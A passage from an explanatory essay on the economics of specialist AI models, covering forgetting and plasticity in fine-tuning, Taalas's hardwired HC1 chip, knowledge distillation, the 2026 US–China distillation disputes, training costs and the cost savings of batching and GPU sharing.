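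With weights of 3 and −1, the network would have answered both questions correctly. Training would have produced those weights if the developer had mixed the old example in with the new one.

McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in 1989, after training a small network on sums that added one and then on sums that added two. As it learned the second set, it lost the ability to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training data is still a standard remedy, though a company that fine-tunes someone else's model often doesn't have the original data.

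The training method also affects how much a network forgets. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on large collections of code and mathematics. Adapters learned less of the new material but preserved more of the network's other abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on example answers. When both methods had reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had done less damage to old skills. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the network's behaviour on the new task had moved from that of the original network.

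Forgetting matters less when a general network is trained for one specialist job. The developer can copy the file before training begins and keep the original network. A model that sorts insurance letters can also do without its knowledge of medieval poetry, provided that the lost weights weren't helping it sort the letters. Forgetting becomes a problem when a company wants one network to learn new jobs year after year and keep doing all the old ones.

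### Can a network wear out?

A network that has been trained extensively may also become worse at learning, which is a different problem from forgetting. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) demonstrated this using a long series of small tasks made from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. In each task, a network had to learn to tell two categories apart before moving on to another pair.

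Each test covered only the pair the network had just studied, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower its score. Even so, accuracy in one version fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a linear network, which has no intermediate layers. Many units had stopped responding to any input, and so had stopped learning. Regularly resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random values kept the network able to learn.

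These small networks started from random weights and were trained on thousands of tasks in succession. Companies that make specialists from a language model usually go back to the same saved model for each job, so the insurance model and the tax model have each been retrained only once, and so has the thousandth specialist. The result matters more for Baseten's idea of a model that keeps learning while it works.

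In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a problem that could affect even the first step. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its original training, and fine-tuned them in the same way to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens then scored over 2% lower on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to growing sensitivity, because the same small change to the weights did more damage in a model that had trained for longer, even when the change was random noise.

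A loss of about 2% still leaves a network that can be changed. The result also comes from one small model that had an unusually large amount of training for its size. Thinking Machines later fine-tuned Llama 3 models without trouble, although they had also had very long training. That doesn't refute Springer and colleagues, because nobody in those experiments compared the finished models with versions that had stopped training earlier. The best general model isn't always the best starting point for a specialised one, so developers may benefit from testing an earlier version.

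### A network fixed in silicon

The Canadian company Taalas has made a network that is as fixed as a chip. In February 2026 it introduced the HC1, a processor with Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. A GPU has to fetch a network's weights from memory repeatedly as it produces an answer. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*, points out that this lets one server run thousands of different models but takes a lot of power and memory traffic. On the HC1, the weights are part of the pattern that the factory prints, beside the circuits that multiply by them, so the chip can't run any other model.

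Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's launch announcement, calls this nearly ten times the state of the art. The comparison uses figures of different origins, several of which appear in heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*:

| System running Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens per second per user | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
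| Nvidia H200 GPU | about 230 | Nvidia |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis, a testing firm |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas |

The HC1 is just under nine times as fast as Cerebras, the fastest rival. Taalas also claimed 73 times the speed of the H200, but that compares the speed one user sees. A GPU serves many users at once, so its total output is much higher than the 230 tokens a second that one user gets. Unless the HC1 serves as many users at full speed, its advantage in total output per chip must be smaller than 73-fold.

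Outsiders have at least seen that the chip is fast. In the public demonstration, heise online got almost 16,000 tokens a second, and CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions. Both read the speed off Taalas's own website, so these aren't independent measurements. AI Central's *Hardwired*, written about three weeks after the launch, noted that nobody had yet published any.

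The claims about cost are even harder to assess. Taalas says the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as competing systems, uses a tenth of the power, and runs at 0.75 cents per million tokens. AI Central compares this running cost with about two cents on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, an advantage of less than three times. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* gives 20 to 49 cents for GPUs, which would make the advantage at least 26 times. The size of the saving therefore depends heavily on which GPU figure is used.

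Taalas gained some of the speed by storing the weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, which makes the model less accurate. A 3-bit number can take only eight values and a 6-bit number 64, while the 16-bit numbers in Meta's original release can take tens of thousands. The company acknowledges that the answers are somewhat worse than when the same model runs on a GPU, and it plans to use a standard 4-bit format in its next generation. A fair comparison would therefore have to measure both quality and speed.

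### Two months for a new model

Because a finished chip cannot be given a new model, Taalas's approach is to make new chips quickly. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), only two of the chip's hundred or more layers change from one model to the next, so the company can keep most of the design and masks. Taalas says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months. AI Central argues that this may be fast enough, because businesses that have tested a model and built products around it often keep it for months or years.

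No one has yet publicly demonstrated the claimed two-month turnaround. Hardwareluxx's *Taalas HC1* casts doubt on it, because preparing a design for the factory and verifying it normally takes several months. SiliconANGLE describes the two months as the time to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, while AI Central describes it as the time until cards can ship. Manufacturing takes weeks or months more, so the two descriptions differ substantially.

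Llama 3.1 8B was released in July 2024, about 19 months before the HC1 appeared. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, took that gap as a sign of a long lead time. The gap isn't conclusive evidence, because Taalas had to develop the whole platform as well as the first model. A second model would be a better test. Bajic expected a mid-sized reasoning model on the same HC1 platform to reach the company's laboratory in spring 2026. But *AMD macht ernst*, a German report from August, describes the existing Taalas chip as running a small version of Llama 3.1, and there is no public sign that the second model has gone into service.

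The next platform, the HC2, is also still a plan. Bajic promised it would run a frontier model and aimed to deploy it in the winter. SiliconANGLE reports that it targets models of about 20 billion weights. Both could be true if Taalas divides a large model among many chips, as Financial Express says it intends to. A model with a trillion weights would then need about fifty chips, and if its developer released a better version, the operator would have to replace all fifty to use it.

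AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed on 6 August 2026 to buy Taalas, which makes the most specialised AI chip on sale. *AMD-Aktie* reports that AMD announced the completion of the purchase on 17 November without giving a price or a date for a product. A Russian report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), puts the price at up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion is conditional. AMD (2026) plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs rather than replace them, and it still expects models to change often. According to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*, its chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run newly developed models.

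### What remains adjustable on the HC1

Even the HC1 can take on new jobs within limits, because it accepts LoRA adapters. ETN's Finnish article *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* states that nobody can fine-tune a model once it is in silicon, but this is true only of the built-in weights. LoRA uses the formula W + BA, which leaves W unaltered. The factory can therefore print W permanently, while B and A sit in a small area of ordinary on-chip memory, which also holds the text that the model is working on.

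A customer could load an adapter for insurance letters in the morning and another for tax forms in the afternoon, and write a new prompt for every request. The memory that holds an adapter limits its size, and an adapter won't turn a 2024 model with 8 billion weights into a current frontier model. The customer needs a new chip for that, as the owner of an outdated ASIC does.

The customer doesn't need a new network, though. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, and anyone can load the same file onto a GPU, change every number in it, and keep the original. The weights are permanent on the HC1 only because Taalas chose to print them into the chip, whereas a GPU reads them from memory, where they can be changed. Premise 1 therefore depends on how an operator deploys a network. Operators who accept fixed weights get the HC1's speed, and others can continue to retrain their networks.

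## How is a small specialist made from a large general model?

Fine-tuning a small network takes little computing, but collecting the examples can be expensive. An insurer that wants a small model to sort its letters needs thousands of letters labelled with the correct category, and employees would normally have to label them. With distillation, a large generalist model (the teacher) labels the letters instead, and the small model (the student) learns from those labels.

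For the insurance letters, distillation has five steps:

1. The developer collects several thousand letters without labels.
2. The teacher reads each letter and produces a category, or a probability for every category.
3. The developer throws out answers that fail whatever checks are available. A program can check the final answer to a sum, but someone has to read a sample of the letters.
4. A training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's.
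5. The developer tests the student on letters that people have labelled and that neither model has seen. A test against the teacher's labels would count the teacher's mistakes as correct.

### Soft targets and temperature

A label only identifies a letter as a complaint, while the teacher's probabilities may also show that it looked a little like a claim and hardly at all like a cancellation. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) called such probabilities soft targets. It gave the example of a photograph of a BMW. A network is very unlikely to mistake the car for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

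A good teacher is often so confident that the small probabilities barely affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues solved this with a setting called temperature, T. A network first computes a score v for each possible answer, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

T is normally 1. A higher value brings the probabilities closer together. For an invented letter, with a student that has had some training, the numbers might be:

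| Category | Teacher's score | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 3 | Student's score | Student at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% | 3 | 57.6% |
| Claim | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% | 0 | 21.2% |
| Cancellation | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0 | 21.2% |

The student already chooses the right category. Further training on the label "complaint" would lower its scores for "claim" and "cancellation" equally, because both are wrong. Training on the soft targets lowers its score for "cancellation" but slightly raises its score for "claim", so the student also learns that "claim" is the more understandable mistake.

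Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which can combine the soft targets with the correct label:

L = λT² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − λ) × (−log q*)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, q* is the student's probability for the correct answer at a temperature of 1, and λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. In the example, the sum in the first part is 0.886, and it would fall to 0.833 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The factor T² compensates for the weaker adjustments that soft targets produce at high temperatures. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results by giving the correct labels much less weight than the soft targets. The finished student runs at a temperature of 1.

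They tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, while a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's soft targets, it made only 74. The large network's training had included safeguards against memorising the examples, such as shifting the images by a pixel or two. The smaller network's ordinary training had none, so size alone doesn't explain the gap between 67 and 146. But matching the soft targets gave the smaller network most of the benefit of those safeguards without training it on shifted images.

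In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still got 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test right, because the soft targets for other digits indicated which of them resembled a 3. After the researchers corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it got 98.6% of the threes right, but they had used the test images to choose the size of the correction.

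### Copying answers or correcting attempts

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so a teacher can supply soft targets at each position in a text. Many developers instead have the teacher answer a large number of questions and fine-tune the student only on the text of its answers. This works even when the teacher's owner keeps its weights and probabilities private.

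The student then practises only on text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, and an early slip can take it into a situation that none of its examples covered. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student answer the questions during training, while the teacher assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) gives the most common rule for scoring a token:

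score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 30% and the teacher gives it 60%, the score is about +0.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning might give one score to a whole solution of several thousand tokens. Scoring each token lets training correct the particular step that went wrong, which *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes as precise credit assignment.

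Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Both started from the same model of 8 billion weights, which had already been trained on a teacher's text and solved 55% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation raised it from 55% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many. These figures exclude the computing time used to train the teacher.

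*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the usual scoring rule strongly discourages the student from writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but barely penalises it for never trying a good approach. The student may therefore learn only some of the teacher's methods, which is often enough for a specialist.

The teacher's scores can become less useful as an answer gets longer, a problem that *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) calls supervision fidelity decay. After the student has taken many poor steps, the teacher is scoring the continuation of a text it would never have written. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that researchers need to check how reliable a teacher is on text the student wrote.

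### What DeepSeek's small models learned from R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a smaller model can learn from finished answers alone. Its model R1, released in January 2025, writes out long reasoning before it answers. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with worked solutions.

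The scores below are for competition mathematics (AIME 2024), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500) and difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond). GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, is included for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
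| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did far worse on the science questions, where guessing among four options would score 25%. The 7-billion-weight student came within five points of R1 on MATH-500 but was 22 points behind on the science questions. This is probably because a small network can learn a way of working through problems more easily than it can store many scientific facts. How close a student comes to its teacher therefore depends heavily on the task, and a good result on the target task is weak evidence of how well the student will do on others.

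The comparison with GPT-4o favours the students because GPT-4o didn't write out long reasoning before answering. Each token from a small model takes little compute, but the students needed many more tokens per answer. The two smallest also had an advantage in mathematics because DeepSeek made them from Alibaba models already specialised in it.

DeepSeek also tried to get the same ability without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-weight model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. More training might have narrowed the gap, but learning from the teacher's worked solutions clearly took less computation.

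### When distillation beats ordinary training

A developer could also skip the teacher and train a small model on ordinary text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when this is the better choice. The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They measured how well each model predicted the next token in new text, expressed as a loss, so lower is better. The student's loss followed this formula to within about 1%:

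L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training with the same N and D. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

The part in brackets shrinks when the student has more weights or more text. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, because its predictions are harder for the student to imitate. Beyond some point the increase in g outweighs the gain from a lower L_T, and a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. The teacher's size isn't in the formula because it mattered only through its effect on L_T.

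Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training if two conditions hold. First, the student's training must be fairly short, because ordinary training catches up when there is enough text and computing. This limit rises with the student's size. Second, the teacher must already exist or have other uses. A developer who has no teacher and needs only one small model does better to train it directly.

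A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether a teacher exists. Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running it takes about two. Suppose a student with 1 billion weights learns from 20 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion weights and trained on 140 billion tokens.

| Stage | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
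| Running the teacher on the student's text | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Training the teacher | 58.8 × 10²⁰ |

When a teacher model is already available, the developer pays only for the first two stages. Training the teacher as well makes the total almost sixteen times as large.

These students learned to predict web text in general, so they were small generalists. The exact limits may differ for a narrow task. But distillation worked best when the student had little text to learn from, and examples of narrow tasks are usually scarce, so distillation probably suits specialists.

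### Parent and offspring

A large general model can produce training data for a small specialist by doing the specialist's job a few thousand times. Engineers use computers to design chips, and OpenAI used AI in designing its Jalapeño chip, but an ASIC doesn't get its abilities by copying a CPU's behaviour.

A specialist can also start from the generalist's weights. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues worked with an image network at Google that sorted photographs into 15,000 categories. To improve it, they made specialists for groups of categories that it tended to confuse, such as different kinds of bridge. Each specialist began as a copy of the general network, and half its further training used photographs from outside its own group, which kept it from memorising the few examples within the group. DeepSeek's student models took their original weights from Alibaba or Meta and their new training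 data from R1.

Progress in general models can therefore help developers build specialists, whereas in Thompson and Spanuth's model, faster improvement in universal chips always raises the break-even volume of a specialised chip. A better generalist can make an existing specialist obsolete, but it also gives the developer a better teacher for the next one. The generalist's ordinary users have usually paid for its training, so the developer only has to pay to run it. The capacity gap limits this benefit, because a very small student may learn less from the newest model than from a weaker one.

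Some specialists aren't made from a general model. A network that learns to forecast the weather from decades of measurements, for example, doesn't need a language model to write its examples. Specialists can also be used to train a generalist. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which several specialist teachers train one student. For each question, a program selects the teacher for that field, and the student learns from that teacher's scores. With this method, a company can develop separate specialists for mathematics and programming and then combine their abilities in a new generalist.

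### Who may use a teacher

These methods depend on access to a suitable teacher. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that allows distillation, so anyone with enough hardware can obtain its probabilities and use the on-policy method. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, and their terms forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. Customers who receive only text can still train a student on finished answers, but they can't score the student's tokens with the teacher's probabilities.

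Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes programs that look for signs of large-scale copying, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. The company is also developing ways to make its models' answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. This is difficult because a good worked solution helps a student model for the same reasons it helps a person.

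### The disputes of 2026

American developers publicly accused Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation several times this year. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a 12 February letter to a US House of Representatives committee in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

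Anthropic reported much larger figures on 10 September. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) adds that a fixed instruction in every request made Claude write out its reasoning, which was then used to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' questions to Claude.

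DeepSeek made its six small models with about 800,000 examples. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of that number, while 151 million is nearly 190 times the 800,000. But an exchange isn't necessarily a useful training example, and the counts come from Anthropic's own records.

The US government supported the accusations. On 8 September, the security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also recommends that American developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers.

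Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which might explain why the list includes newer models, but not how DeepSeek could have distilled them by mid-2025.

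China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models, so the disagreement is about permission. Computer Weekly points out that American developers are also accused of training on other people's data without consent. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

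Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, gave a sharper reply in June, after Anthropic first accused Alibaba. He accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and protect a monopoly (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). SenseTime was later one of the seven laboratories Anthropic named in its September report.

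The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to prove where a model's abilities came from. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable to make K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That is consistent with distillation, but K3 could also have learned the name from text on the web that Claude had written. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The best test would be to compare K3 with a version trained without Claude's outputs, which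 only Moonshot could make.

K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is neither small nor a specialist. A developer can use distillation to build a rival generalist as well as a cheap model for insurance letters, so the owners of the best teacher models have a reason to restrict access for everyone. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us". That would be plausible if they only imitated one teacher, but OpenAI's letter describes them combining generated data with a form of reinforcement learning, which can improve a student model beyond the answers it copied.

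## Does free copying free AI models from the economics of volume?

Volume matters for a specialised chip because its buyers share the cost of the design. A neural network can also be expensive to create. Its owner can copy it for almost nothing, but each copy needs a processor to run on, and running a network is cheap only when many requests arrive at about the same time. Free copying therefore may not make a specialist model worthwhile for only a handful of users.

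### Training, adapting, copying and running

Llama 3.1 8B, the small Meta model that Taalas built into its chip, shows how widely the four costs of a network differ. The amounts below assume that a GPU rents for $2 an hour, within the $1.50 to $3.00 range that Denain and Wu (2026) use for their estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Cost | What it pays for | Rough amount |
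|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 1.46 million GPU-hours, by Meta's count | $2.9 million |
| Adapting | training an adapter on 10 million tokens | less than $1 |
| Copying | moving a 16-gigabyte file | at most a dollar or two |
| Running | producing a million tokens | 5 cents to $2.70 |

The first two amounts leave out salaries, data, testing and failed attempts. The range for running the model is wide because the cost depends on how many requests share the processor.

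Copying a network does not provide hardware to run it, whereas buying another chip does. An operator who wants to run two copies at full speed at the same time needs two processors.

### The fixed cost of a frontier model

Frontier models cost far more to train than Llama 3.1 8B. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated the cost of 45 models that were among the ten largest training runs when they came out. It counted the energy used and the value the hardware lost during the final training run, and found that costs grew 2.4-fold a year. The full paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), also estimated costs from computer rental prices. These estimates were about twice as high but grew at a similar rate, 2.6-fold a year.

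Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks Epoch's data to July 2026. The most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Costs have therefore about doubled each year, growing a little more slowly than before, though the individual estimates are very uncertain.

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies with far smaller budgets. To estimate the cost of a run, Denain and Wu divide the number of arithmetic operations by the speed GPUs actually reach, usually 15% to 35% of their maximum,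 and multiply the resulting hours by the rental price. The estimates have wide margins of error, but all three companies clearly spent most of the money on things other than final runs.

Anthropic's accounts show how a developer recovers such a fixed cost. The company published them this year in an S-1, the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives these figures, some of them its own estimates:

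| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's computing budget in the first period and 27% in the second. Spending on training, research and internal use grew fivefold, but revenue grew 14-fold, so this spending fell from $1.03 to 36 cents per dollar of revenue. A popular chip becomes cheaper to supply in the same way. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic has to keep paying for research to stay competitive, and some of the internal use is ordinary work.

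The developer of a specialist model can avoid most of this fixed cost by starting from someone else's network. Premise 2 therefore fails for creating most specialist models, though it holds for the frontier models that many of them come from.

### What a batch saves

A GPU has to read the network's weights from memory for every token. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B. The multiplications for one token take less than 0.02 milliseconds. With only one request, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

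If 64 people have requests in progress, the GPU can read each weight once and use it for all 64. Requests handled together this way form a batch. But the GPU also stores intermediate results for each request's text, and it has to read these separately. For Llama 3.1 8B, they take up about 0.26 gigabytes per request when the text is 2,000 tokens long.

A simple formula gives the cost of one token:

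cost per token = p × max[(S/b + K)/β, 2N/F]

Here p is the price of the GPU per second, S the size of the weights in memory, b the number of requests in the batch, and K the size of one request's stored results. The GPU reads β gigabytes a second and performs F arithmetic operations a second, and the network has N weights. The formula takes the larger of the two times because the GPU can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower activity determines the total time.

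For one request, S/b + K is 16.26 gigabytes, which takes 4.85 milliseconds to read. At $2 an hour, that costs $2.70 per million tokens. For 64 requests served together, S/b + K is 0.25 + 0.26, or about 0.51 gigabytes per token, and the cost falls to 8.5 cents per million tokens.

| Requests in the batch | Memory read per token | Cost per million tokens | Speed for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 GB | $2.70 | 206 tokens a second |
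| 8 | 2.3 GB | 38 cents | 185 |
| 64 | 0.51 GB | 8.5 cents | 102 |
| 240 | 0.33 GB | 5.5 cents | 42 |

Real costs are higher than these figures, which leave out reading the prompt and assume that the memory always runs at full speed.

Batching 64 requests makes each token 32 times cheaper, but increasing the batch to 240 saves only another third, because K doesn't shrink. At 240 requests, the stored results and the weights fill the H100's 80 gigabytes. With very short texts, K would almost disappear, and tokens would keep getting cheaper until the arithmetic became the slower part, at about 295 requests. A million tokens would then cost about one cent.

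Some large generalists need even bigger batches. Most of the 671 billion weights in DeepSeek's R1 belong to groups called experts, and in most layers each token goes to only eight of 256 experts. The GPUs therefore read 37 billion weights per token when serving one request. With 64 simultaneous requests, different tokens go to different experts. If tokens were assigned at random, the batch would use about 87% of the experts, and the GPUs would read roughly 585 billion weights in all. That is about 9 billion per token, only four times fewer than for a single request. R1's operator needs hundreds more simultaneous requests to get the full benefit of the design.

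The expression S/b + K has the same form as κ + TFC/N, the cost of a specialised chip in Thompson and Spanuth's model. In both, the fixed amount per user falls as more users share it. However, a chip maker can spread the design cost over several years of sales, while requests can share a batch only if they are in progress at the same time. Even a small company can fill a batch by saving up work that isn't urgent. An insurer, for example, can process a day's letters together at night, but it can't do this with customers who are waiting for a reply.

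### When a larger generalist is cheaper to run

The Chinese company Alibaba rents out access to thousands of models, many of which receive few requests. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of models that each receive 0.037 requests a second, or one every 27 seconds, and take about 17 seconds to answer each one. Each model therefore has on average only 0.6 requests in progress, so it rarely has several to process together as a batch.

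If n models each receive a requests a second and need T seconds per answer, the expected number of models with at least one request in progress is:

n × (1 − e^(−aT))

On average, about 46 of 100 such models are active at once. An operator who gives each active model its own GPU needs about 46 GPUs, plus some for busy moments, to handle fewer than four requests a second. If one generalist of the same size could do all 100 jobs, it would have about 62 requests in progress, and by the cost formula a single GPU could handle them in one batch.

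The generalist can even be much larger and still cost less per token. A model like Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights needs several GPUs to hold them, but it reads only about 2.8 gigabytes per token when it processes 64 requests at once. An 8-billion-weight specialist that answers one request at a time reads 16.3 gigabytes, so its tokens cost almost six times as much. With seven requests at once, however, the specialist reads less per token than the larger model does with 64.

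A specialised model's small size is therefore an advantage only if people use the model enough. This threshold is much lower than the tens of thousands of chips that a specialised chip design needs, but the model has to meet it throughout the day, while the chip designer has to meet theirs only once.

### What Alibaba saved by sharing processors

Xiang and colleagues measured how much capacity seldom-used models wasted, using data on 779 models, 167.6 million requests and about 30,000 GPUs. The least popular 94.1% of the models received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of the GPUs, or about 5,300. On average, a request to one of these models took up roughly 16 times as much GPU capacity as a request to a popular model. Differences in model size may account for some of this gap.

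An operator can put several models on one GPU, but the models in Alibaba's service averaged 25.1 gigabytes, so only two or three fit in its memory. The operator can also keep models in the computer's ordinary memory and load each one onto the GPU when a request for it arrives. Existing systems of this type completed each request before switching models, so a user whose model wasn't loaded might have to wait for someone else's long answer to finish.

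Xiang and colleagues built Aegaeon to switch models in the middle of an answer. The system pauses one request between two tokens, saves its stored results, loads another model and works on that model's requests for a while. Their improvements cut the overhead of a switch by up to 97%, to less than a second. About half the switches were almost instantaneous because Aegaeon had loaded the next model in advance. The system can hide the pauses from users by holding back some finished tokens and releasing them at a steady pace.

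Aegaeon served up to 70 models in a test with 16 GPUs. Xiang and colleagues describe this as seven models per GPU, but they count only the ten GPUs that produced answers. The other six processed the prompts, so the figure for all 16 is 4.4 models per GPU.

Alibaba then used Aegaeon for 47 of the models in its service, which cut the number of GPUs needed to run them by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. The GPUs had been busy 13% to 34% of the time on average, and this rose to 48%. Over 70 hours of monitoring, Xiang and colleagues saw no interruptions and no failures to meet the company's speed targets.

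The saving is partly due to how many spare GPUs the old arrangement had. Nineteen of the models need four GPUs each and the other 28 need one, so a single copy of every model would occupy only 104 GPUs. Alibaba had more than eleven times that number, in part to cope with sudden demand and breakdowns. An operator with fewer spare copies would save less by sharing. Aegaeon also works best when users can wait. The targets in the main tests allowed ten seconds for the first token. When the researchers made both targets five times stricter, allowing only two seconds for the first token, Aegaeon no longer did better than a system that kept its models in memory permanently.

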